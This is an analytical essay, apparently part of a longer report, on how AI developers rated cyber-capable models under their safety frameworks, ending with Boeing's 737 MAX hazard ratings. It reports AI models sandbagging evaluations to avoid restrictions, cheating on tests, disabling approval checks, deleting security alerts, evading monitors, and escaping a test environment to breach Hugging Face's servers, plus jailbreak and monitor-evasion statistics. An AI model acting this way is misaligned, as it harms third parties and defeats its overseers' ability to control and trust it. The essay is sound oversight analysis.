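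By then, though, crossing the threshold required fairly little more of Anthropic. It had launched the ambitious security projects by April and was already publishing Risk Reports. *Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that on 6 October, five weeks before declaring the threshold met, the company completed another planned measure, an automated system for finding jailbreaks that it compared with its bug bounties. If version 2.2 had still applied, a doubling in the pace of AI progress would probably have required Anthropic to protect its weights against theft by states or stop. The February rewrite mattered most because it let Anthropic admit that it had crossed the threshold without having to halt.

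## The dispute over what GPT-5.3-Codex's High rating required

In February 2026, critics accused OpenAI of skipping one of the safeguards that its High tier required for GPT-5.3-Codex. They accepted that the model belonged in that tier. Anthropic's critics, by contrast, accused the company of moving its thresholds.

GPT-5.3-Codex writes software and can work through long tasks on a computer. OpenAI released it on 5 February and rated it High for cybersecurity, the first of its models to get that rating. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes the rating as precautionary, since the company had no definitive evidence that the model reached the threshold.

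### Three warning tests

OpenAI looked at past cyberattacks that did severe harm and concluded that each required three skills: finding advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to spread the damage or avoid detection. It uses one test per skill as a warning sign. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three. Irregular, an outside security lab, ran further tests on a near-final version of the model.

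| Test | What the model has to do | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture the flag (OpenAI) | Solve professional-level hacking puzzles | About the same | About the same |
| CVE-Bench (OpenAI) | Find and exploit real flaws in web applications | 87% | 90% |
| Cyber Range (OpenAI) | Carry out whole attacks on simulated networks | 53% | 80% |
| Network attacks (Irregular) | Carry out common kinds of attack on networks | 68% | 86% |
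| Vulnerability research (Irregular) | Find flaws and write exploits for them | 75% | 72% |
| Evasion (Irregular) | Get past detection and defences | 52% | 53% |
| CyScenarioBench (Irregular) | Plan and carry out multi-stage operations under realistic constraints | Not reported | None solved |

The new model scored nearly the same on the first two tests as its predecessor, which OpenAI had kept below High because it was not consistent enough. On CVE-Bench, OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, or 102 attempts, so the three-point gap amounts to about three extra successes, which chance alone could easily produce.

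Most of the case for the higher tier therefore comes from the Cyber Range, where GPT-5.3-Codex passed 12 of 15 scenarios (80%) and its predecessor passed eight. A pass means at least one success in 16 tries. A model that succeeded on 10% of tries would pass a scenario about 81% of the time (1 − 0.9^16 ≈ 0.81). The 80% is the share of these networks that the model can sometimes break into, and its success rate on a single try could be much lower.

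Some individual successes are more informative than the total. In one scenario, the model had to notice that a server was running a modified program, find a copy, work out how it functioned and use a flaw in it to take over the server. Earlier models had managed this only when OpenAI gave them the memory addresses they needed. Another scenario locks out an attacker who sets off too many alarms. GPT-5.3-Codex set them off, found a key that OpenAI had accidentally left in a log, used it to enter the alarm system, deleted the alerts and completed the scenario. After OpenAI closed this gap, the model failed the scenario, though it kept trying similar tricks.

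OpenAI regards passing all three tests as necessary but not sufficient for a High rating. The puzzles follow scripted paths, CVE-Bench covers only web applications, and the simulated networks have no defenders to notice an intruder and respond. The simulated networks are also tidier than real ones, which makes the right path easier to find.

Irregular's results are the best evidence that the rating was too high. GPT-5.2-thinking, an older general-purpose model, matched or beat GPT-5.3-Codex in all three of Irregular's ordinary categories, although Irregular used different supporting software for at least one of the older models. The score of zero on CyScenarioBench matters more, because that test closely resembles the complete attacks described in the High threshold.

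But automated discovery and exploitation of flaws is enough for High on its own, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, used GPT-5.3-Codex to find new bugs in open and closed software. With evidence on both sides, a precautionary rating was reasonable. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, praises OpenAI for it because he believes a developer should treat a model as High unless it knows otherwise.

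### One clause, two readings

The Midas Project, a group that tracks AI companies' safety promises, complained that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards against misalignment, which might lead a model to deceive its developers or sabotage their research. The complaint had legal weight because California's SB 53, in force since January, requires large developers to follow their own published frameworks.

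OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only to a model that also had long-range autonomy, and that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked it. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the company was confident it had complied with the law. OpenAI had already added a note to the system card saying the company had "recently realized" the framework's wording was ambiguous.

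The wording is in a table, where the safeguards column for a model rated High in cybersecurity includes safeguards "meeting High standard against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment". That column doesn't mention autonomy, but the neighbouring column on risks does. OpenAI warns there that a model's ability to get past sandboxes or monitoring, "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, could undermine the company's control of every other risk. It defines long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out a long enough series of actions to complete a task, such as a cyberattack, without human direction.

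OpenAI's reading has some support. The misalignment safeguards address the risk in the neighbouring column, and a model without autonomy doesn't pose that risk. Elsewhere in the framework, OpenAI lists a misalignment report as a potential response when a model has long-range autonomy and is High in any area, so it had connected misalignment with autonomy before the dispute.

The Midas Project's reading fits the text better. The safeguards column has its own conditions, such as "for external deployment", and OpenAI could have added autonomy to them. Under an appendix to the framework, one way to meet the misalignment standard is to show through evaluations that the model cannot act autonomously. This option makes sense if the requirement covers every model rated High in cybersecurity, but hardly any model could use it if the requirement covered only autonomous models.

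Several critics went further and denied that there was any ambiguity, including Mowshowitz and Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of the advocacy group Encode. This seems too strong, because *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had already found the clause unclear in April 2025, when nothing depended on the answer. It concluded that a High cyber rating "probably" triggered misalignment safeguards but might do so only when combined with long-range autonomy.

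The same commentary makes it harder to excuse OpenAI for leaving the clause unchanged, since the problem had been public for ten months. In November 2025 OpenAI also predicted that its models would cross the High cyber threshold "in the near future". It had time to fix the wording before it mattered, as the Midas Project argued it should have.

OpenAI's defence also did not depend on the words "large-scale internal deployment". At launch, OpenAI wrote that its team had used early versions of the model to improve the training and support the deployment of later ones, and that many of its researchers and engineers found their jobs fundamentally different from two months earlier.

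### Autonomy measured by proxy

What OpenAI knew about the model's autonomy matters under both readings. Under the Midas Project's reading, OpenAI could have met the standard by showing that the model lacked long-range autonomy, while under OpenAI's reading, the duty did not arise unless the model had such autonomy.

OpenAI conceded that it had no robust tests for long-range autonomy and no settled pass mark. It relied on proxies such as Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, and on the judgement of its experts, including the Safety Advisory Group. According to Mowshowitz, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 77% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, up from 64% for its predecessor, but without a pass mark nobody can tell whether a score of 77% indicates long-range autonomy.

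Other evidence in the system card is mixed. CAISI saw the model still making progress on hard cyber tasks after tens of hours of analysis and 50 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). OpenAI took the Cyber Range results as a sign of "improved long-horizon autonomy". But the model scored zero on CyScenarioBench, where a model that could run a whole attack alone should have solved something. That score therefore supports OpenAI's position on autonomy, although it also casts doubt on the High cyber rating.

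Mowshowitz makes an argument that works on either reading of the clause. OpenAI rated the model High in cybersecurity because it could not rule out that capability. It could not rule out long-range autonomy either, but it treated the lack of proof that the model had this capability as a reason to do nothing more. If a developer must show that a model lacks one capability to avoid the duties attached to it, the developer should have to show the same for the other, especially when its tests for the second are worse. This seems right, and it makes the clause's wording less important than the published dispute suggests.

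As a partial safeguard, OpenAI had been monitoring its staff's use of Codex, including this model, for five months, and it thought the results indicated that the model had a low tendency towards misconduct. But the monitoring examined the model's actions only after the fact, so it could detect harm but not stop it. OpenAI acknowledged that this would not have been adequate for a formal report on the safeguards for internal use. If the duty applied, OpenAI had probably not met it.

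Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes deliberately underperformed on questions about its capabilities, in some cases after reasoning about "optimizing for survival" by avoiding restrictions on its deployment. Such behaviour makes a low score weaker evidence that a model lacks a skill, but a high score still counts because a model cannot demonstrate a skill it doesn't have. Underperforming could not have lowered the model's tier in biology, which OpenAI already treated as High, but it is a bigger problem when low scores are used to rule out a capability.

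OpenAI did rule out High capability in AI self-improvement, partly based on a test in which the model must diagnose real problems that had each delayed an OpenAI team by at least a day. GPT-5.3-Codex did slightly worse on this test than the model it replaced, and Mowshowitz wanted OpenAI to examine the questions where it did worse. Apollo's finding does not show that the model was deliberately underperforming on this test. OpenAI's one defence against this is to count refusals as successes when it decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, but that doesn't catch a model that deliberately gives a wrong answer.

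Later experience with another model supports the case for caution about proxies. In July 2026 OpenAI described how an internal model built to work alone for very long periods had behaved in unwanted ways that existing evaluations had not captured. Staff noticed because they had limited and monitored its use. They paused access, wrote new tests and added safeguards. When OpenAI replayed some earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct, and OpenAI judged what they missed to be of low severity. In one missed case, the model unnecessarily started a second copy of Codex with the approval checks switched off. This shows how tests designed for shorter tasks can miss what a model does over longer ones, though it does not prove that GPT-5.3-Codex behaved badly.

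### A correct tier with fewer duties

If the Midas Project was right about the clause, OpenAI gave the model a suitably cautious rating but then interpreted one of the resulting duties so narrowly that it no longer applied. The High rating added no safeguards against the model's own misconduct beyond those OpenAI would have had under a lower rating.

This kind of error is harder to notice than under-rating. People may suspect that a model with a low rating is more dangerous than the developer admits, whereas a High rating looks like caution. A developer under commercial pressure also has less reason to understate the rating if it can narrow the duties instead. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, on the "enormous amount of pressure" it created to declare that models lacked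 dangerous capabilities. Karnofsky did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions as a result. Still, the same pressure could influence how a developer interprets a clause, without changing the published rating.

Gallagher points out that no independent body could settle the dispute before the model's release. Afterwards, California's Attorney General would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and neither that office nor a court appears to have ruled on the complaint. Nolan (2026) returned to the clause in July in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, after OpenAI models had broken into another company's systems. The Midas Project's founder said the models clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were.

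The clause also seems to be unchanged. In February OpenAI promised to state its intended meaning explicitly in a future version of the framework. In May it instead published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how its practices fit California and EU law and covers internal models only in some cases. OpenAI (2026) explained that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation, including for practices that go beyond the law. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was preparing a new version, but on 1 September OpenAI was still using the April 2025 version to rate Astra. At the end of that month it was still "working on a framework" for its newer safety practices.

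OpenAI changed its practice before its wording. Under the internal controls it announced in August, a flagged process stops unless staff confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. This comes much closer to preventing harm than the monitoring it used in February. In November, OpenAI listed alignment tests and close monitoring among its safeguards for internal deployment.

Mowshowitz also notes that, awkwardly, OpenAI was vulnerable to the complaint because it had made a fairly specific commitment and had been honest about what its monitoring could not do. A company with a vaguer framework would have given the Midas Project less basis for one.

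### What the rating cost legitimate users

OpenAI did apply the safeguards against misuse, and some of them restricted its customers' access. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI held back full API access at launch. People who logged in could use the model's advanced cyber abilities by default, but those who often used the riskier ones had to verify their identity through the Trusted Access for Cyber programme. OpenAI could send risky requests to a less capable model, and could warn, restrict or ban an account.

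Security professionals are the most likely to run into these controls, because testing a client's defences or taking malware apart can look just like preparing an attack. OpenAI expected its monitoring to flag valuable work, and set up the trusted programme partly for that reason. If GPT-5.3-Codex was below the High threshold, these burdens resulted from over-rating it.

The monitoring had two stages. A fast classifier picked out conversations about cybersecurity, and a slower reasoning model then checked them for harmful or high-risk material. OpenAI tested the second stage on deliberately hard examples, including borderline cases and jailbreaks that had evaded an earlier version.

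| Second-stage monitor, hard examples | Dangerous items it caught (recall) | Flagged items that were dangerous (precision) |
|---|---|---|
| Users' prompts | 77.8% | 37.1% |
| The model's responses | 88.8% | 24.1% |

About 63% of the prompts and 76% of the responses that the monitor flagged did not belong in the restricted categories. OpenAI accepted this because it preferred blocking some harmless work to missing dangerous work.

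A security professional cannot tell from these figures how often the monitor will interrupt ordinary work. Real conversations are mostly easier to judge than the test examples, which should mean fewer mistakes. But dangerous conversations are much rarer in real use, which lowers precision, the share of flags that are correct. If 100 of every 100,000 cybersecurity conversations were dangerous, a monitor that caught 89 of them and wrongly flagged only 1% of the rest would raise 999 false alarms, and only about 8% of its flags would be correct.

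False alarms from an over-sensitive monitor frustrate some users and also weaken the protection itself. OpenAI warned that they add to the workload of automated and human reviewers and can delay the discovery of real attackers.

The safeguards also did not keep out everyone they were meant to stop. Testers hired to break the second-stage monitor found six complete universal jailbreaks and 14 partial ones in 1,375 hours of attacks. The UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak in about ten hours. It worked on about 78% of a set of forbidden requests, with up to 200 tries per request. OpenAI decided that the testers' jailbreaks did not justify delaying the release and said it would fix them.

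If every attempt had the same chance of success, 78% within 200 tries would mean about 0.75% per try, or some 130 attempts for each success. A patient attacker could manage that, but each failure gives OpenAI another chance to notice the account and shut it down. OpenAI's case that it had sufficiently minimised the risk depended heavily on this second line of defence. It therefore depended on reviewers finding the attacker among all the security professionals whom the monitor had flagged by mistake.

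## GPT-5.6 Sol's rating and the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI published the system card for GPT-5.6 Sol, its new flagship model, on 9 July 2026 and rated the model High for cybersecurity. It had given the same rating to GPT-5.3-Codex in February and to two more models since then. OpenAI concluded that Sol had not reached Critical, the tier at which it must halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Within days, Sol and a stronger research model, both under test with reduced safeguards, broke into Hugging Face's systems, and critics argued that at least one of the two models looked Critical.

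### The tests behind the rating

In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the main evidence against a Critical rating comes from a test on real software. Sol received the source code of widely used, well-defended programs, including browsers, and had days to find unknown flaws and turn them into working attacks. It could follow many lines of investigation at once, and automated checks outside its control determined whether an attack worked. Sol found credible flaws and in some cases gained partial control of the program it was attacking. Its predecessor, GPT-5.5, could use one flaw only to cause a crash, and Sol got considerably further with it. But Sol produced no working critical-severity exploit against any of the programs in their standard configurations.

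OpenAI thought that Sol searched widely enough but was poor at judging which leads to keep pursuing and how to turn a crash into an attack. This shortfall is fairly narrow, because a model that already finds the flaws and gains partial control might need only somewhat better judgement, or many more tries, to complete an attack.

Irregular, the outside lab that had also tested GPT-5.3-Codex, gave Sol 197 challenges in finding and exploiting unknown flaws in current software and hardware. Sol solved 19, or about 10%, while GPT-5.5 had solved 11 of 205, or about 5%. Sol solved 5 of 44 easy challenges, 10 of 77 medium ones, 4 of 67 hard ones and none of the nine in the top "Elite" group. Nine attempts are too few to rule out a success rate as high as about 28% in that group.

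Some of the 19 successes were serious. Sol found a flaw in a widely deployed database system that let users with read-only access change and delete data, and another that let a malicious phone app read other apps' private data. So OpenAI knew before the breach that Sol could find and exploit unknown flaws in real products, which is one part of the Critical definition. Irregular found that Sol still struggled to attack hardened targets and to run a whole operation discreetly.

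The UK AI Security Institute tested Sol on a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network. Sol completed it in 7 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 completed it in 2 of 10. If the two models were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 7% of the time, so Sol was probably better, but ten attempts per model are too few to show by how much. Sol never finished the attack on a second network with more security measures, though it reached step 21 of 23 three times. The institute concluded that Sol could attack at least small company networks with weak security, once someone had given it a way in and told it to attack. It cautioned that real networks are larger and more complicated.

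On this evidence, High was a reasonable rating for Sol. The system card also includes a warning about how Sol tends to behave. METR tried to measure how long a software task Sol could complete alone, but did not consider its result robust because Sol cheated unusually often. The UK institute saw Sol attempt to cheat in 12% of its cyber test samples. OpenAI found that Sol went beyond what a user had asked for more often than GPT-5.5 did, though still rarely. None of these tendencies counted towards the cybersecurity tier, which depends on what a model can do.

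### A stronger model with no published rating

On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had escaped a restricted test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been measuring how well the models could attack software, and it had reduced their safeguards so that refusals would not hide their abilities. The models were trying to get the test answers. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that the models ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. The intrusion began on 10 July, one day after OpenAI published Sol's rating.

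OpenAI at first attributed the breach to a combination of models, including Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model". Five weeks later, in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI reported that an internal research model of about Sol's size had driven the main intrusion. It said Sol's agents (running copies of a model that act on their own) had reproduced one exploit and copied some private test data into a public dataset.

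OpenAI never intended to release the research model, and it appears to have published no rating for it before or after the breach. On 28 July it promised to take its findings to the Safety Advisory Group and the board's safety committee under the Preparedness Framework. Its August account of the breach gives no tier for the research model. When OpenAI restated on 7 August that its earlier models were High and not Critical, it named Sol but not the research model. On 1 September OpenAI described Astra as the first model it had designated Critical, so it had evidently not designated the research model Critical. Staff may have assessed the research model and placed it below Critical, or they may never have formally rated it.

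OpenAI still needs to rate a model that it plans to keep inside the company, because the Critical tier's duties apply regardless of release plans. In the framework, OpenAI also commits to measuring capabilities both during development and before release.

### The Critical definition, clause by clause

A model can reach OpenAI's Critical rating in two ways. The first is to build working exploits, without human help, for unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in "many hardened real-world critical systems". The second is to carry out novel attack strategies against hardened targets, given only a broad goal.

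In July, Nolan asked several critics whether the internal model had met the criteria for Critical. Nathan Calvin of Encode thought it looked "awfully like" it had. Tyler Johnson, founder of the Midas Project, said that on a plain reading it had, because the models had worked independently over a weekend and combined several unknown flaws. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if this was not Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked. OpenAI did not answer Fortune's specific questions about the threshold and pointed to its continuing review.

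Johnson himself raised the main doubt about "all severity levels", which is that the phrase might require a more severe exploit than any in the breach, such as one that gives an attacker control of the kernel, the core of an operating system. The definition gives no severity scale. The agents did gain full control of at least one Hugging Face production machine, which most security staff would call severe. They later gained similar control of a machine at OpenAI, but Axios reports that they used a recently disclosed flaw, and the clause counts only unknown ones.

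The critics' case is weakest on whether the agents exploited **many hardened critical systems**. The agents exploited flaws in OpenAI's research systems, at Hugging Face, and in an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company. They also entered accounts on a few other services using exposed credentials, which takes no exploit. Three organisations are hardly "many", and outsiders cannot easily tell how well defended each one was.

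However, at least one of the systems was arguably critical. The framework gives "military or industrial systems, or OpenAI infrastructure" as examples of what an attacker with such a model might hack, and the agents obtained administrator access to part of OpenAI's cloud infrastructure.

The breach fits the **no human intervention** clause best. OpenAI's staff chose the test and reduced the safeguards, but nobody directed the attack or picked Hugging Face as a target.

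Many copies of the research model pooled their work during the breach. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that an outside analysis by METR and Redwood Research, which covers 7 to 13 July, focuses on this collaboration. OpenAI believes that pooling took the agents well beyond what any one of them could have done alone. OpenAI evidently counts what a group of copies can achieve together, since it later let Astra use up to 64 subagents in the tests that led to its Critical rating. This counts against arguing for a lower rating on the grounds that the breach required many copies working together.

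**Novel strategy.** The critics have a stronger case under the second route to Critical, which contains neither "many" nor "all severity levels". The framework's first example of novel operations is those "involving novel zero-days", and the attack was novel by that standard. OpenAI practically conceded this on 21 July, when it wrote that advanced models can exploit "novel attack paths in real-world systems without source-code access". Sol had been given the source code in the test that ruled out Critical, so the real attack was harder than the test in this respect.

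The agents also had a broad goal, which was to solve a benchmark, and they decided for themselves that breaking into Hugging Face might help. The benchmark called for advanced exploitation, so the idea of attacking something did not come from the models, which slightly weakens the critics' case.

The remaining question is whether the targets were "hardened". OpenAI had described its test environment as "highly isolated", but the agents got out of it. Still, a breached target always looks weaker in hindsight, and OpenAI has since strengthened its research systems a great deal. A reader who wants to keep the research model below Critical has to argue that none of the targets was hardened. That is possible, but it would be awkward for OpenAI to argue this about its own defences.

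The research model probably met the second condition, and OpenAI has not published a reason to think otherwise. The case against Sol's rating is much weaker, because reproducing an exploit takes less skill than discovering one. Later tests also support its High rating. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes 22 challenges based on the kinds of software OpenAI uses internally, nearly all with previously unknown flaws, and Sol broke one. Sol's rating is disputed, but the published evidence mostly supports it. If OpenAI under-rated a model in July, it was more likely the research model, which had no published rating.

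Some of the danger in July also came from the model's tendency to attack, which the cyber threshold does not measure. After the breach, OpenAI built a test in which a model facing very hard tasks could try to compromise the surrounding security systems instead of solving them. Without production safeguards, Sol tried to in 56% of runs, and the more capable Astra never did. Even if a developer rated both models' abilities correctly, the tiers would not show which one was more likely to attack somebody. The framework leaves that risk to its required safeguards against misalignment, which critics said OpenAI had skipped in February.

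### Would production safeguards have prevented it?

OpenAI wrote on 1 September that retrospective testing led it to believe its production safeguards at the time would have prevented the breach. Its August account gives some of the evidence. Models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the released ChatGPT's instructions and supporting software. OpenAI's automatic reviewer, which checks an agent's proposed actions, would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. OpenAI also calculated that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the models entered Hugging Face's systems.

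The claim is plausible, but a hundredfold reduction alone would not be enough. If the 56% figure is the right starting point, the safeguards reduce it to 0.56% per run. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the tasks in the benchmark behind the breach. With one run on each of those tasks, OpenAI should still expect about one attempt to compromise something (198 × 0.0056 ≈ 1.1), and the chance of at least one attempt would be about two in three. An attempt is far from a successful intrusion, and the other safeguards might well stop it, but the word "prevented" is accurate only if they do.

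Attacks are also easier to catch in old records than in progress. OpenAI had used its investigation to make its monitor better at recognising the kind of behaviour seen in the breach, so a good result on those events is weaker evidence that the monitor would catch the next attack, which may look different.

Even if OpenAI's claim is entirely right, it concerns the safety of its released products, while the tier depends on capability. The breach also happened during development, when the production safeguards were not running.

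### How Astra reached the top tier

OpenAI says that Astra took no part in the Hugging Face breach. However, Axios reports that another model from the same family gained an administrator credential inside OpenAI's systems during a separate test on 19 July.

OpenAI rated Astra in two steps. First, after a few days of internal tests and some expert assessment, staff decided on the night of 6 August that they could not rule out Critical, and OpenAI announced this precautionary rating the next day.

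The second step, on 1 September, required positive evidence. The most persuasive evidence came from tests in which OpenAI's experts had Astra attack a widely used browser and an operating-system kernel. They gave Astra the source code, ordinary research tools and a goal. The experts supervised for safety and checked the results, but could not offer ideas or steer the research. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack that escaped the browser's protections. The experts then noticed that this version of the browser lacked some of the usual defences, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. In the kernel test, Astra took less than 12 hours to turn an ordinary user's access into full control.

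Astra also outperformed Sol on other tests. It broke ten of the 22 internal-software targets, of which Sol had broken one. On a later set of Irregular's challenges with real software and hardware, Astra solved 86 of 226 and Sol solved 34. On Irregular's multi-stage operations, Astra's average success rate was 59%, compared with 27% for Sol.

But Astra does not fully meet the definition either. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven Elite challenges. A browser and a kernel are only two systems, and OpenAI has to count Irregular's findings in phones, browsers and cloud databases to come close to "many". The experts' request to try the official browser release was also a small intervention, though they gave no technical help with it.

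OpenAI was right not to treat these points as decisive. A developer that waited for a model to match every word of the Critical definition would apply the rating long after the model had become dangerous. But the same generous reading would make it hard to rate July's research model below Critical. OpenAI could reply that attacking a current browser or kernel is generally harder than attacking an online service, and that it observed Astra under controlled conditions instead of reconstructing events afterwards. Both distinctions are fair, but outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI relied on them unless it publishes an assessment of the research model.

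### What the higher tier cost

OpenAI's response to these two events is a rare example of the burden a higher tier places on a developer. The total overstates that burden, because OpenAI would have borne part of it after the breach whatever rating it gave Astra.

| What OpenAI gave up | Main cause |
|---|---|
| Research runs in which models could execute code or use tools with internet access, until staff cleared each kind of work | Breach |
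| Two weeks of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models meant for release | Breach |
| Computing power to monitor all tool-using training and tests of models at Sol's level or above | Breach |
| Computing power to monitor every other use of Astra with tools | Rating |
| Astra work that did not yet meet the strictest security controls | Rating |
| A large training run for future versions of Astra, on hold until 28 August | Both |
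| An earlier and less restricted release of Astra | Mostly the rating |

News reports disagreed about the two-week pause. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) quotes the company as saying its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", and links the pause to the framework's commitment on Critical models. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) likewise reports that OpenAI first spoke of pausing some work after assessing Astra.

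The dates suggest that the breach, rather than Astra's rating, caused OpenAI's two-week pause. On 18 August OpenAI described the pause as already over, so it must have started by 4 August, at least two days before staff decided they could not rule out Critical for Astra. In September OpenAI also wrote that it had paused after the breach to strengthen its training systems. Early results from Astra may have added to OpenAI's concern.

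OpenAI kept the large training run on hold while it set higher safety and security standards for the training environment. This delay is harder to attribute to either the breach or the new rating, because both gave OpenAI reason for it. Some smaller experimental runs were still on hold on 1 September.

The Critical tier's duty to halt development is stricter than anything in the table. OpenAI let work on Astra continue if it met the new controls. This complies with the duty if those controls were the safeguards OpenAI had to specify first, which seems to be how OpenAI understood it.

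Monitoring is the only burden with a published figure, an overhead of roughly 20%, and the rating accounts for only part of it. To illustrate with invented numbers, if tool-using training and tests take 50 units of computing power and Astra's other work with tools takes 30, monitoring the training and tests uses 10 units, which OpenAI would have needed after the breach anyway. The Critical rating adds 6 units to monitor the other work. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI does not intend to bill customers for the overhead.

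The breach therefore made Astra's rating cheaper. In the earlier example, a developer that stood to lose $50 million by over-rating a model and $100 million by under-rating it had a cut-off of about 33%. If a breach has already forced the developer to pay for $30 million of the higher tier's safeguards, choosing that tier costs only $20 million more. The cut-off falls to 20 / (20 + 100), or about 17%, so the developer would choose the higher tier on weaker evidence even if its views about the danger hadn't changed.

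In early July, OpenAI had not yet built most of these controls, and a Critical rating for Sol would have obliged it to halt development of its new flagship. There is no sign that this influenced the rating, and the test results support High on their own. But OpenAI had a much stronger incentive to avoid a Critical rating in July than in August, when it had already slowed down.

A company that pauses alone loses computing power, and it also loses time to its rivals. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Anthropic had released a safer version of Mythos, its most cyber-capable model, in June. When OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic said that its own guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI's loss was limited because it released Astra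 on 3 September, 27 days after announcing that the model might be Critical.

Customers were also worse off, because at first only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced security work. OpenAI planned to widen access later through a programme for defenders.

OpenAI's monitoring is less reliable with Astra than it would have been with Sol. At launch, OpenAI reported that Astra had more control over what its written reasoning reveals and was less likely to include incriminating details. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI had seen evasion mainly under such instructions, and its other tests found Astra better behaved than Sol. On 9 September, OpenAI added a caution to the system card that finding no failures in its alignment tests does not establish that the model is reliable.

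OpenAI has kept building on Astra since then. It added GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna to Astra's system card on 22 September. A week later it added Dots, a line of agents that run continuously on Astra, so its monitoring now has to cover a Critical model at all hours.

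## How Boeing rated a failure of the 737 MAX's flight-control software

Aircraft makers rate how severe a failure would be, and the rating determines how rare the failure must be. Boeing put a malfunction of the 737 MAX's flight-control software in the second-lowest of four severity classes. Two MAX crashes, off Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killed 346 people and showed that this rating was too low. OpenAI's rating of GPT-5.6 Sol is disputed but has not been shown to be wrong.

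### Four classes and their limits

Early in a design, engineers carry out a functional hazard assessment. They ask what would happen if each function failed, or acted when it shouldn't, and put the result in a severity class. Indonesian investigators explain the classes in KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), which covers the first crash. (KNKT is Indonesia's transport safety committee.)

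| Class | Effect of the failure | Highest probability allowed per flight hour | Failures allowed in 500,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, slightly more work for the crew | May exceed the Major limit | No fixed number here |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins, significantly more work | 1 in 100,000 | 5 |
| Hazardous | Much smaller margins, and a crew too burdened to rely on | 1 in 10 million | 0.05 |
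| Catastrophic | The aircraft cannot continue to fly and land safely | 1 in 1 billion | 0.0005 |

The last column uses KNKT's estimate of the MAX fleet's total flying time before the first crash. Over that much flying, a failure at the Major limit would happen about five times, while one at the Catastrophic limit would have a 1 in 2,000 chance of happening. Elsewhere KNKT describes an older, three-class scheme in which Major has the stricter limit of 1 in 10 million, but its analysis of Boeing's software uses the limits above.

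A second rule is that no single failure, however unlikely, may cause a catastrophic one. The rule protects against overconfident calculations. Nobody can test a part for a billion hours, so a claim that it fails only once in that time rests largely on theory. Engineers can much more easily show that a part fails once in 100,000 hours. If two such parts fail independently, the chance that both fail in the same hour is 1 in 10 billion.

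### Software that trusted one sensor

The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tended to push the plane's nose up when the plane was already flying at a steep angle to the oncoming air. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to counter this. When a sensor measured a steep angle during manual flight with the flaps up, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down.

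Pilots could reverse the movement with electric trim switches, which also tilt the stabilizer. But if the sensor still showed a steep angle, MCAS would act again five seconds after they released the switches. The MAX had a sensor on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one of them on any flight. On the Lion Air aircraft that crashed off Indonesia, that sensor read about 21 degrees too high.

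In late 2012, Boeing had used a flight simulator to assess an unintended activation of the software. It rated the failure Major in normal flight and Hazardous in the wider operational envelope, which includes manoeuvres such as a tightening turn. Aircraft seldom make such manoeuvres, so a fault is unlikely to occur during one. If an aircraft spent 1% of its time in them, a fault that occurred once in 100,000 hours would coincide with one once in 10 million hours, which just meets the Hazardous limit. The Major rating mattered more because it covered the conditions in which the aircraft spent nearly all its time.

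*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), examines Boeing's reasoning. Boeing expected pilots to notice the stabilizer moving and return to level flight by pulling back on the control column or using electric trim. If the movement continued, Boeing expected them to follow a procedure they had already learned for a "runaway" stabilizer, which includes switching off the electric trim. These assumptions were consistent with guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, and Boeing used them for all its models.

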